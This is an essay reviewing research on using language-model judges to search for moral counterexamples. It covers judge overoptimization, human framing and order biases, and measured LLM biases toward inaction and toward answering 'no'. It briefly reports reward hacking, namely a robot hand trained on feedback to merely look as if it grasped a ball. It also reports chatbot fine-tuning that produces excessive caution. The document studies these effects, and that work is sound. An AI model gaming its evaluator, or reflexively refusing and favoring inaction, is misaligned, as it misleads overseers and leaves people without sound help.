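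On 476 financial tables, average quality fell from 0.792 to 0.772, and 44% of the loss came with the first revision. On 272 tables from other documents, quality hardly changed. For many tables, some of the eight outputs were better than the first, but the judge mostly failed to pick them. On the financial tables, the version it scored highest was on average worse than the first output, however Kim broke ties. On the other tables, its choice achieved 20% to 28% of the possible improvement. Kim also tried other judges, pairwise comparison, and rules that accepted a revision only if it scored much higher. None of them improved on the first output in both datasets.

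An extra experiment suggests that this loss, which looks like overoptimization, has another cause. Kim repeated the revisions on 99 financial tables, replacing the judge's comments with a general request to improve the output, and the loss was the same. The generator was rewriting correct tables to fit its own HTML conventions, for example by turning row labels into merged headers that the reference didn't have. In a separate comparison, also without the judge's comments, an instruction to keep the existing structure unless the image clearly showed a mistake cut severe losses from 3.6% to 0.8% of the financial tables.

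Kim had no human ratings, and table markup has little to do with ethics, but a moral scenario also has structure that a revision can destroy. A generator revising the transplant case to make it more shocking might add a grieving family whose suffering outweighs the benefit to the five patients. The killing would then no longer produce the best outcome, so the best-outcome principle would not permit it. The judge would probably rate the act as even worse, and the search would report a higher conflict score for a case that was no longer a counterexample.

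### A search needs only one good case

Reward-model curves show an average because a chatbot's user gets whichever answer the system selects. A philosopher can read many selected cases and discard most of them, since one real counterexample refutes a principle that allows no exceptions. The average can therefore be misleading. A list in which every case has a human conflict score of 1 has a higher average than one in which 15% of cases score 3.5 and the rest score −0.6, but only the second list contains a strong counterexample.

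Suppose that 1 scenario in 1,000 is a real counterexample, and that the judge flags 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but the calculation applies to any judge. Of 100,000 scenarios, 100 are real counterexamples. The judge flags 90 of them and about 500 others, so about 15% of the flagged cases are real. If someone reads 20 independent flagged cases, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.847²⁰, or about 96%. If only 1% of flagged cases were real, the chance would be 18%.

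A system that reports one flagged case at random does much worse. Iyengar gives its chance of being right after N draws as

(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ),

where s is the chance that a scenario gets flagged and a is the chance that it is both flagged and real. With the numbers above, this is 6.8% after 100 scenarios and 15.2% after 1,000, and it can never exceed 15.3%. Reading 20 cases does far more good than generating more of them.

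The weak assumption here is that the flagged cases are independent. If the 20 cases are five versions each of four ideas, the chance of finding a real one drops from 96% to about 48%. Asking more judges to screen the list may not help much, because some false cases fool nearly all of them. Iyengar found that at least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems.

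### When overoptimization costs time and when it costs truth

If readers can recognize false counterexamples, overoptimization mostly wastes their time. Anyone who reads the nurse's case, for example, will see that she did nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of finding a real counterexample, someone has to read 19 flagged cases if 15% are real, and 299 if only 1% are. At two minutes per case, 19 cases take about 40 minutes and 299 take about ten hours. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* assigned a penalty to each wrong program that passed its tests, and found that further attempts soon brought diminishing and then negative returns. A search for moral counterexamples can likewise have a best stopping point even if human ratings never fall.

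Readers also make mistakes, and these matter more as real cases become rarer. Suppose that readers accept 90% of real counterexamples and 5% of false ones. If 15% of the flagged cases are real, about 24% of the cases readers accept are false. If only 1% are real, about 85% of the accepted cases are false. These percentages would be higher if readers shared the judge's errors. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a way of doing economic theory with language models, similarly distinguishes the checking model's false alarms, which take up human time, from mistakes that the proposing and checking models share, which can go undetected.

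A search can also mislead when nobody reads the cases. In the example above, the judge flags about 590 of 100,000 scenarios, but it would flag 500 even for a principle with no counterexamples. Someone who compared the two principles by their number of flagged cases would see a small difference and miss that one has 100 counterexamples in the sample and the other has none.

An unsuccessful search can be just as misleading. If 1% of flagged cases are real counterexamples, someone who reads 20 cases has an 82% chance of finding none, and might wrongly conclude that the principle is safe.

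The damage can build up if the search uses its own results. A system that amends a principle after every flagged case will add unnecessary exceptions, so later rounds will test a different principle. A system that shows the generator its earlier finds as examples may get more of the same mistakes. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical model of discovery by AI, describes how invalid results can accumulate faster than real ones and shape what the system generates next if the rate of false acceptances stays fixed while new discoveries become rarer.

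### The missing experiment

To test whether the reward-model curves carry over, researchers would need human ratings of moral cases selected at several values of n, using one generator and one judge.

Six principles would be a reasonable start. Two should permit too much, such as the best-outcome principle and the claim that an act is permissible whenever everyone affected consents. Two should forbid too much, such as absolute bans on lying and on breaking promises. Using both kinds matters because a judge that allows too few exceptions distorts their results in opposite directions. The fifth should be an invented rule, like Jin and colleagues' rule about cannonballs. The last should have almost no counterexamples, such as the principle that it is wrong to torture someone purely for fun, so that nearly everything the judge flags will be an error.

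For each principle, a generator would write 100,000 scenarios and the judge would rate them all. The causal templates that Fränken and colleagues used could help to control their structure. The experiment would use n = 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. One pool can supply all five values, as it did for Gao and colleagues. If N scenarios are sorted from lowest to highest conflict score, the scenario in position i wins a random draw of n with probability

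C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For n = 10,000, the top 50 scenarios have more than 99% of the total probability, so people could simply read those and weight their ratings accordingly. For smaller n, they would read 50 scenarios drawn with these probabilities. If more than 50 scenarios tie for the top score, a random 50 of them would do.

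That makes 1,500 readings. If 25 people rate each case and each person rates 30, the experiment needs 1,250 people, about three times as many as Schröder and colleagues recruited. The raters should see only the scenario and the act, not the principle, the judge's score or the value of n. The selected cases should be mixed with ordinary acts and famous counterexamples. Raters should also answer questions about the stated facts, which would reveal who had pictured a different case. Someone else should check whether the principle applies to each case, and count the case as a failure if it doesn't.

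A smaller group of philosophers should see both the case and the principle, and say whether the case refutes the principle. Such a panel is feasible, since researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy for *MoReBench* (2025), a test of models' moral reasoning. Several philosophers should read each case, because the raters in Drucker and Mahowald's study often disagreed.

| Human conflict score as n grows | What it would mean |
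|---|---|
| Rises, then falls while the judge's score still rises | The reward-model curves carry over |
| Rises, then levels off as scores tie at the top | The lag carries over but the fall does not |
| Keeps rising along with the judge's score | The curves do not carry over in this range |
| Falls from the start | The search begins where the judge is already unreliable |

The strongest evidence that the curves carry over would be a successful prediction. Researchers would fit Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to the results up to n = 100, then publish its forecasts for n = 1,000 and 10,000 before collecting ratings at those values. If people's average ratings vary by about 2 points from case to case, the uncertainty in a drop averaged over all six principles would be around 0.2 points. The experiment could therefore detect a half-point drop in that average, but could not reliably detect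 one that small for a single principle.

Researchers should also report the share of selected cases that people count as real counterexamples, because it can hold steady while the average human score falls. The curve would then carry over but do little harm to someone who reads the cases. Repeating the experiment with a weaker judge would test another prediction from the reward-model work, that the human score should peak lower. Training a generator against the judge should come later, since it would need new scenarios and new human ratings at every stage.

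## How far can the human verdicts themselves be trusted?

Human ratings can be a poor standard even when a model judge predicts them perfectly. Psychologists have found that people's moral verdicts depend on the wording of a case and on the case they read just before it, as well as on the act itself. A search that put every scenario to a human panel instead of a model judge could therefore still return bad counterexamples.

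### The same outcomes in different words

The classic demonstration of framing effects is a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, in which a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One group of participants chose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and one with a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first program, and that under the second there was a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 would. The options are the same in both versions, but 72% of the first group chose the certain program, compared with 22% of the second.

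A similar effect appears in the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) reported that people are more likely to agree with diverting it when the choice is worded as saving the five than as killing the one. The order in which people read the dilemmas also affected their answers in one series, but had no major effect in two others. Petrinovich and O'Neill caution that the wording and order effects were not always large and did not always appear.

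McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined 146 experiments with nearly 50,000 participants. Each experiment described the same options by their good outcomes in one version and their bad outcomes in the other. When each person saw only one version, the average effect was half a standard deviation (d = 0.50). But small studies with weak effects were missing from the published record, and many results were suspiciously close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. After the team added estimates for 93 results that appeared to be missing, the average effect fell to 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28). On a question that splits people evenly, a d of 0.50 shifts opinion by about 20 percentage points, and a d of 0.22 shifts it by about 9.

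About 85% of these estimates came from the disease problem or a variant of it, so there is much less evidence about other moral cases. People given the disease problem also say which program they favor, which is not quite the same as saying which is right. But the 25 estimates from scenarios without risk to human life averaged 0.43, not significantly below the 0.51 for life-and-death scenarios, so the effect isn't confined to choices about who lives.

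Verdicts depend on the wording of the question as well as the wording of the case. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, people were more likely to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". The difference needn't be a mistake, since the words mean different things, but a researcher's choice of word partly determines the gold standard.

Some other reported influences have not held up. According to the Experimental Philosophy Blog, framing effects still look solid, but many findings on priming, in which subtle cues supposedly influence judgments, have failed to replicate. McDonald and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis which found that bad smells and cleaning products affect moral judgment less than many psychologists had claimed.

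### Order effects in professional philosophers

One reply is that these experiments tested the wrong people, because philosophers have practice with hypothetical cases and might give steadier verdicts. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this the expertise defense and notes that it is easy to test.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of dilemmas in different orders to philosophers, other academics and people outside academia. One pair consisted of Switch, the trolley case above, and Push, in which the only way to save the five is to shove a heavy man into the trolley's path. People who judge Push first tend to condemn it and then judge Switch more harshly than they otherwise would, whereas people who judge Switch first often approve of it but still condemn Push. The order effects were about the same size in all three groups.

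Order also seemed to influence which principles the philosophers accepted. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it, which would explain why Push is worse than Switch. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 46% after seeing Push first. When the experimenters ordered two pairs of scenarios to sway opinion in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. He suspects that many philosophers reach a verdict for reasons they don't notice and then choose a principle that fits it.

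In 2015 the same two researchers tried to remove the effects. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways to describe the case. These participants spent about twice as long on the trolley cases as the others did.

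People's moral judgments can shift with the order and wording of the problems, even when those people are philosophers. In one trolley problem, Switch, diverting a runaway trolley saves five people but kills one. On a scale where 7 means extremely morally bad, participants rated this 3.2 on average when the problem came first and 4.2 when it came second. Wording mattered in disaster problems modeled on Tversky and Kahneman's, which offer a choice between a program with a certain outcome and a risky one. 79% of philosophers chose the risky program when the outcomes were described as deaths, compared with 32% when they were described as lives saved. For other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Philosophers who said that they knew these problems well, had expertise in them or already held stable opinions were no less biased than the rest.

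The effect on principles did not replicate. In the new experiment, 59% of philosophers endorsed double effect after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing the other case first. This makes the claim about principles much less secure than the claim about cases, but it doesn't refute the earlier result. The two experiments differed in several ways, and only 66 philosophers took a version close to the original without already knowing the earlier research.

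The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that framing effects may be partly rational. People might read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", which would make the certain program better in the first version than in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the same words should then have had the same effect wherever they appeared, but people who had just seen a similar problem in the opposite frame split more evenly between the two programs. They also argue that experts should have known the numbers were meant to be exact.

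### From instability to distrust

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher and one of McDonald's co-authors, uses these findings to argue against relying on moral intuitions alone. If people give opposite verdicts on the same act under two equivalent descriptions, at least one verdict must be wrong. Framing changes moral verdicts in many circumstances, and we ought to know that it does. He concludes that in those circumstances we aren't justified in trusting an intuition unless something else we believe supports it. The argument doesn't show that any particular verdict is false.

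Peter Singer and Joshua Greene take sides on which intuitions to discard. Singer argues that we recoil from pushing the man because, for most of human history, people could only kill each other at close range, so evolution gave us a strong aversion to that kind of violence. He sees no reason to think that closeness itself matters morally. Greene's theory is that quick emotional responses typically lead us to forbid such acts, while slower deliberation favors the best outcome. He adds that quick responses deserve little trust on problems for which neither evolution, culture nor personal experience has prepared us. Rehren (2024) notes in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* that much of the support for Greene's theory comes from experiments that interfere with deliberation, for example by limiting people's time.

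Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 data bear on both claims. Instead of Push, some participants read a case called Drop, where a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor into the trolley's path. The average ratings were 5.3 for Push, 4.5 for Drop and 3.7 for Switch. About half of the difference between Push and Switch disappears when nobody touches the victim, as Singer would expect. Double effect is meant to explain the other half, because the victim in Drop is still a means of stopping the trolley. The data fit Greene's theory less well. Participants who had to reflect were less likely to rate the two acts in a pair as equally bad (39% compared with 54%), and they judged Push and Drop somewhat more harshly. Greene could reply that these highly educated people spent the extra time finding justifications for an emotional response.

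Sunstein (2005) argues in *Moral heuristics* that many intuitions come from rules of thumb that usually work but sometimes misfire, so unusual cases in particular might mislead us. One such rule is to avoid decisions that you know will kill someone. Some defenders of the best-outcome principle blame a similar rule for our horror at the surgeon. Sunstein concludes that we shouldn't treat such intuitions as fixed points.

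Mikhail (2005), in *Moral heuristics or moral competence?*, objects that this theory explains people's errors but not what they do when they judge well. He also defends strange cases, pointing out that researchers throughout the cognitive sciences use unfamiliar stimuli to uncover hidden structure. Frances Kamm, whose moral philosophy relies heavily on intricate invented cases, defends them on similar grounds. Real killings usually involve malice, fear and uncertainty about what would have happened otherwise. A contrived case can remove these and vary one factor at a time. Drop, for example, separates touching a victim from using him.

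This defense works best for matched pairs of cases. A search that keeps the highest-scoring cases doesn't produce matched pairs, and those cases may differ from ordinary ones in many ways at once. Even in matched pairs, the order of presentation changes people's verdicts, so a philosopher who isolates the right factor must still account for which case people read first.

### Reliable on average

Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, accepts that unreliable judgments need outside support but denies that framing makes moral judgments unreliable enough to need it. She infers that if 90% of people call an act right under one description and 20% do under another, 70% would have answered differently under the other description. In the published results she collected, most of them on order effects, the difference averaged about 20 points, which leaves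 about 80% of judgments unchanged. Sinnott-Armstrong had named a 45% chance of error as clearly too high, and Demaree-Cotton thinks 80% stability is probably enough to give a judgment some initial justification.

If 20% of people change their verdict when the description changes, the guaranteed average error rate across the two descriptions is only 10%, because each of those people must be wrong under one description but may be right under the other. Stable verdicts can also be wrong, and framing experiments can't detect those errors.

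McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between two groups gives only the minimum share of individuals who would change their minds. When 62% of philosophers endorse double effect after seeing the cases in one order and 46% after the other, at least 16% must be sensitive to order. If some people move in each direction, the share could in principle be as high as 92%. That extreme is implausible, but only experiments that show both versions to the same people can narrow the range. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, ran such an experiment on four types of framing and concluded that the results strengthened the case against some moral judgments.

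The two sides nearly agree on the size of the average effect, since 20 points corresponds to a d of about 0.50, McDonald and colleagues' estimate before correction. They mostly disagree about how much unreliability is too much, which McDonald and colleagues say depends partly on the stakes.

Demaree-Cotton also expects framing to matter less when people hold a strong view about a clear case. In one of the studies she cites, 94% of people found diverting the trolley acceptable when they read that case first and 78% when they read it second, but order had no significant effect on verdicts about pushing the man. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's much larger 2015 sample, order did affect verdicts about pushing, but only by 0.3 points, compared with 1 point for diverting the trolley. These results are encouraging for the transplant case, which provokes a similarly strong reaction.

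Framing can make a verdict much stronger or weaker without reversing it. *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) argues that this alone is a problem for moral philosophy, even if framing rarely changes which intuition a person has. These shifts in strength are a bigger problem for a search, because the conflict score depends on how strongly people condemn an act.

### Selecting for bias

Demaree-Cotton uses the average rate at which verdicts change between frames because people usually can't know in advance which frame they will meet or which answer they will give. In a search that keeps only descriptions producing a target verdict, the selection rule determines both. She points out that verdicts in the direction a frame favors are more likely than average to depend on that frame. In the disease problem, about 50% of answers depend on the frame, assuming it moves nobody in the opposite direction.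 Among the 72% who favored the certain program when it "saved" people, the share is 50/72, or 69%.

If a search tries several equivalent descriptions of one act and keeps the one that people condemn most, the entire gain in score comes from human bias, because the considered judgment is the same for every description. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 2 points on the scale from −4 to +4, an effect of 0.22 to 0.50 standard deviations moves the average by 0.4 to 1 point for a single choice of words. With several choices, their effects might add up, as they seemed to when Schwitzgebel and Cushman arranged two pairs of scenarios in the same direction, but little is known about how framing effects combine.

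A search among different acts can do more damage, because a rule of thumb that fails in unusual cases makes its largest errors in the kinds of cases the search looks for. Suppose the considered conflict scores of a generator's scenarios follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In 99% of scenarios, people's raw verdicts match their considered ones. In the other 1%, a faulty rule of thumb adds 3 points to the raw conflict score. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores the cap at 4.

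| Keep cases with a raw score above | Share of cases kept | Kept cases with a misfire | Average raw score | Average considered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (keep everything) | 100% | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 16.7% | 6% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 3.1% | 27% | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.6% | 79% | 3.7 | 1.3 |

The panel's raw score keeps climbing while the considered score rises and then falls. This is overoptimization with the human panel as the proxy and considered judgment as the gold standard. The error comes from the panel's bias rather than from a model, and a larger panel would share that bias.

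The fall depends on the misfires being rare and large. If human bias were independent of the considered judgment and both followed bell curves, the earlier result about regression would apply, and harder selection would keep improving the cases, though by less than the increase in raw scores. Nobody has measured how human bias is distributed across thousands of generated scenarios, so it is unclear which assumption is closer to the truth.

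### Deciding what counts as a bias

The table depends on knowing which cases are misfires. This is fairly easy for framing, because almost everyone agrees that "200 saved" and "400 dead" describe the same result when the numbers are exact. It is much harder for omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by failing to act. Suppose a disease kills 10 in 10,000 children, and a vaccine would prevent it but kill 5 in 10,000. Refusing the vaccine doubles the risk to the child, so many people would call it a bias if a parent refused because causing a death seems worse than letting one happen.

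If you snatch a life preserver from a drowning person or fail to offer your own, the person drowns either way. In the 2012 study, only 25% to 38% of philosophers, depending on the order of presentation, rated the act and the omission as morally equal in a dilemma of this kind. Between 54% and 58% agreed that it is worse to save people by actively killing someone than by allowing someone to die, a distinction between doing and allowing harm that many moral theories defend. The same psychological tendency is at work in the parent and the philosophers, and an experiment can measure its strength. But measuring people's reactions can't show whether the tendency is a mistake, because that depends on whether the difference between doing and allowing matters morally.

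The philosopher Tamara Horowitz argued in 1998 that intuitions about doing and allowing reflect the psychology behind the disease problem, in which people weigh losses more heavily than missed gains. Kamm replied that the distinction between doing and allowing differs from the one between losses and missed gains. For example, a drowning person whom nobody helps suffers a loss, but the bystanders have not killed anyone. Even a correct psychological explanation would leave open whether people ought to respond to the feature they respond to.

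Some of the evidence on omissions reveals mistakes whichever moral view is right. In experiments by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron that Demaree-Cotton cites, 80% of people judged a harmful act worse than an omission when the omission came first, but only 50% did when the act came first. The order can't change which view is correct, so some of those people were wrong, though the result doesn't show which order misled them. In a reply to his critics, Sunstein (2005) argues that we can identify moral errors without taking a contentious moral position. That seems right for inconsistencies like this one, but not for the preference for omissions itself. He concedes in the original article that clear, uncontroversial examples of intuitive moral error are hard to find.

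Deciding whether a verdict is a counterexample to a principle or the result of bias therefore often requires reflective equilibrium. This method allows someone to discard the verdict and keep the principle, but they need a reason other than the conflict between the two. A reader who condemns the health minister might notice that she would not condemn him if the girl were unnamed, decide that a name can't matter that much, and withdraw her verdict. A utilitarian who dismisses every objection to the best-outcome principle as omission bias has given no such reason. Judgments about which features matter may be a more stable basis for this method than verdicts on whole cases. Dabbagh, in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, discusses a study in which framing did not affect judgments about which features matter.

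Even a careful reader can give a search's results too much weight. Forty selected cases in which someone kills one person to save several may all draw on the same aversion to killing. If that aversion tracks something morally important, the later cases add little to the first few, and if it doesn't, none of the forty is good evidence.

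## Does a model trained on human verdicts compound their biases?

A learned moral judge can absorb the biases in its training data and also make mistakes of its own. Whether this makes it worse than the people it learned from depends on how the two kinds of error are related. The model's own mistakes might be unrelated to human bias, exaggerate it, or offset it. Existing studies contain likely examples of all three.

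Gao and colleagues used a model in place of human raters, so their reward-model curves only show what happens when a proxy departs from its labels. They say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out a second source of overoptimization, the gap between the labels and what people intend. One of their examples is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. Even if a reward model had predicted the raters' approval perfectly, the hand would still not have held the ball. Bias in human moral verdicts is a gap of the same kind, so the curves can't show its effects.

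### Adding, multiplying and cancelling

A case's conflict score V has the same three parts as the judge's rating:

V = T + H + M

T is the score that considered judgment would give, H is the part due to human bias, and M is the part due to model error. Suppose that all three follow bell curves with mean zero, and that T is independent of both errors. Among cases with score v, the average considered score is then

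E[T | V = v] = v · Var(T) / Var(V),

where Var(V) = Var(T) + Var(H) + Var(M) + 2·Cov(H, M). The earlier formula for a single error had no covariance term. The covariance is positive if the model exaggerates human bias and negative if it offsets it. The table uses variances of 1 for T and 0.25 for each error.

| Judge | V | Var(V) | Average T when V = 3 | Average H | Average M | Average T, best of 100 |
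|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | T + H | 1.25 | 2.4 | 0.6 | none | 2.24 |
| Model with independent errors | T + H + M | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.05 |
| Model that doubles human bias (M = H) | T + 2H | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.77 |
| Model that cancels human bias (M = −H) | T | 1 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.51 |

If the model's errors are independent of people's, the two add up, and a case that scores 3 is really worth 2. If the model doubles people's bias, the variance of that bias quadruples, and the same score is worth only 1.5. If the model cancels the bias, the case is worth the full 3. The differences are smaller in the last column, which compares searches that draw the same number of candidates, because a judge with larger errors gives high scores more often.

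If H and M only partly cancel, the model may still be a worse judge than people. Var(V) is 1.5 + 0.5ρ, where ρ is the correlation between H and M, so with these variances the model matches people only at ρ = −0.5 and is worse than them at any weaker negative correlation.

A judge that doubles human verdicts, V = 2(T + H), ranks cases exactly as people do, so best-of-n selects the same ones. Exaggeration makes the ranking worse only if it inflates the bias (H) more than the rest of the verdict (T).

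Suppose a human panel then rates the selected cases. Its ratings are T + H, so if the errors are independent, cases that the model scored 3 get an average of 2.5 from the panel. This removes the half point of model error but leaves the half point of human bias, which adding more people wouldn't reduce. Keeping only cases that the panel also scores at 3 brings the average considered score back to 2.4, the figure for people alone. If the model had cancelled human bias, the panel would do harm by putting it back.

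Retraining the judge on fresh human labels has a similar limit. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with new labels for each, adds βd·ln k to the gold score. This counters the score's eventual fall but not the loss from regression, and the estimate assumes that α and β stay constant across rounds. Fresh labels from the same kind of raters would also contain the same bias.

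The problem might be worse than the bell curves suggest. In the earlier example, a faulty rule of thumb added 3 points to 1% of cases, and the cases that people scored above 3 had an average considered score of 1.3. If a model doubled those errors to 6 points and made no others, the cases it scored above 3 would have an average considered score of 0.4.

### A bias toward inaction and a bias toward "no"

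Of the biases people have, omission bias is the best candidate for one that models amplify. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, asked models to advise on dilemmas or to answer them as a person would. In the first of four studies, they compared the models with a representative sample of 285 people in the United States on 22 dilemmas. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*.

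In thirteen of the dilemmas, weighing costs and benefits conflicted with following moral rules, such as in deciding whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The models favored inaction more strongly than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a rule. In the other nine, self-interest conflicted with the common good, such as in deciding whether to save water in a drought, and the models were more altruistic than people.

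Much of that altruism may be omission bias again, though it could look like freedom from a human bias. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing, such as staying in a job you hate that helps many people.

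Cheung and colleagues replicated the omission bias in a preregistered study with 474 people and found that most models, unlike people, were also biased toward answering "no". A third study, with 491 people, replicated both model biases on everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. In one example, your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model contradicts itself if it answers "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and when asked whether to stay on it. 404 Media reports that the gap between "yes" and "no" on the Reddit dilemmas was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

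In the error model, a stronger omission bias means that M rises with H, so the trained model multiplies a human error. The bias toward "no" is mostly new, because people show little of it. Even the omission result looks less like multiplication in the Reddit dilemmas, where Dolan reports that people showed neither bias.

The bias toward "no" is also easier to call a mistake than the bias toward inaction. Someone who thinks that doing harm is worse than allowing it can defend some preference for inaction, but a verdict shouldn't depend on whether the question is phrased positively or negatively. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) argues that, in tests of models, readers may legitimately understand two paraphrases differently, but when one question negates the other, researchers can specify in advance how the answer should change.

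The effect of the bias toward "no" on a search depends on how the question is worded. If the question is whether an act is permissible, every unwarranted "no" looks like a counterexample to a principle that permits the act. If the question is whether the act is wrong, the same bias hides real counterexamples. A judge that rates acts on a scale may avoid the problem, since it never answers yes or no. Omission bias is harder to avoid by rewording the question. It raises the conflict scores of cases where someone actively harms one person to help others, and a search for counterexamples to the best-outcome principle produces many of those cases.

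### Two ways of learning from people

In their last study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to look for the source of these biases. Dolan reports that the version fine-tuned as a chatbot had strong omission and yes–no biases, while the version with no fine-tuning and Centaur, a version trained further on people's answers in psychology experiments, did not. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from fine-tuning models for chatbot use. Maier told Dolan that asking people how much they like a model's replies, a common way to align chatbots, isn't enough to detect or avoid such biases.

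So what a model learns from people may matter a great deal. Centaur learned from their answers, which is close to how one would train a dedicated moral judge, and it did not amplify these two biases. The chatbot was trained to give replies that the company and its users approve of, and they may readily approve of a reply that recommends caution. A search that uses a general chatbot as its judge would be affected by that training, even though nobody designed it to predict moral verdicts.

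This evidence comes from one family of models, and Centaur's training differs from the chatbot's in several ways besides the kind of human data. Centaur also did no better than the ordinary Llama model on Schröder and colleagues' reworded scenarios, so a model can avoid these two biases and still judge unusual cases badly.

Chatbots also differ widely in how much they favor inaction. Lee, Song and colleagues (*OMIT the Action*, 2026) tested eight of them on 218 dilemmas, each in two versions that reverse what happens if the agent does nothing. In one dilemma, a friend can kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits for your instruction, and in the second, the friend will do it unless you stop them. Lee and colleagues say a model shows omission bias when it chooses inaction both times, since the deer then lives in the first version and dies in the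 second.

| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 55.0% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 29.8% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 49.1% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 11.0% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 27.4% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% |

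The larger model in each family had the lower rate of omission bias, and Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned toward action. These rates don't show how the models compare with people. Choosing inaction always meant answering "no", so the test can't separate omission bias from the bias toward "no". Someone who thinks it isn't their place to interfere could also choose inaction in both versions without contradicting themselves.

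Lee and colleagues began with 657 dilemmas and had a language model answer each one from five philosophical perspectives, such as utilitarianism and care ethics. They kept a dilemma only if at least two perspectives consistently favored opposite outcomes. The eight models had an average omission-bias rate of about 30% on these contested dilemmas, compared with about 12% on a random sample of the discarded ones, even though the selection didn't use the eight models' answers. A counterexample search that looks for philosophically contested cases could concentrate the bias in the same way, before anyone selects on the judge's score.

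Models can also favor action over inaction in famous dilemmas. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini recommended diverting the trolley in 99.2% of 1,000 requests. GPT-4o did so in 41.5%, and otherwise mostly answered "no" or gave no clear answer. o1-mini recommended pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley 40.1% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-4o. A single omission bias shared by all models can't explain these results.

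### Whom a self-driving car should spare

In the Moral Machine experiment, people chose what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave similar choices to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The models mostly chose to save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do, but their preferences were often stronger. Takemoto suggests that models may lean toward "more uncompromising decisions" than people.

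bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the comparison to 52 models. The table gives approximate results for two groups of models. A value of 0.6 means that having the preferred feature raises a group's chance of being spared by 60 percentage points, averaged over everything else in the scenario.

| Preference | People | GPT-4 versions | Most GPT-4o versions |
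|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 | 0.9 |
| People obeying the law over those breaking it | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fit people over less fit people | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

GPT-4's preference for humans over pets was about 1.5 times as strong as people's, while its preference for pedestrians was five times as strong. It would therefore rank some cases differently from people, giving much more weight to who was in the car. If the models had strengthened every preference by the same factor, a search would select the same cases as with human raters.

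Some of the exaggeration may only reflect comparing one model with the average of many people. People disagree with each other, so their average preference is mild even if each person's is firm. A model that always gave the majority's answer would show stronger preferences than that average, even though most people would agree with it on every case.

A model can reverse a human bias without removing it, as the preference for sparing fit people shows. If fitness should make no difference to who is spared, humans have a bias of 0.2 toward fit people, and the GPT-4 versions have a smaller bias of 0.1 against them. Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Haiku have a bias of about 0.5 against fit people, which is larger than the human bias. These three models also favor people of lower social status by 0.3, while humans favor those of higher status by 0.3.

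GPT-4o models favor the young by 0.2, compared with 0.5 for people. The models' weaker preference is an improvement only if people give age too much weight.

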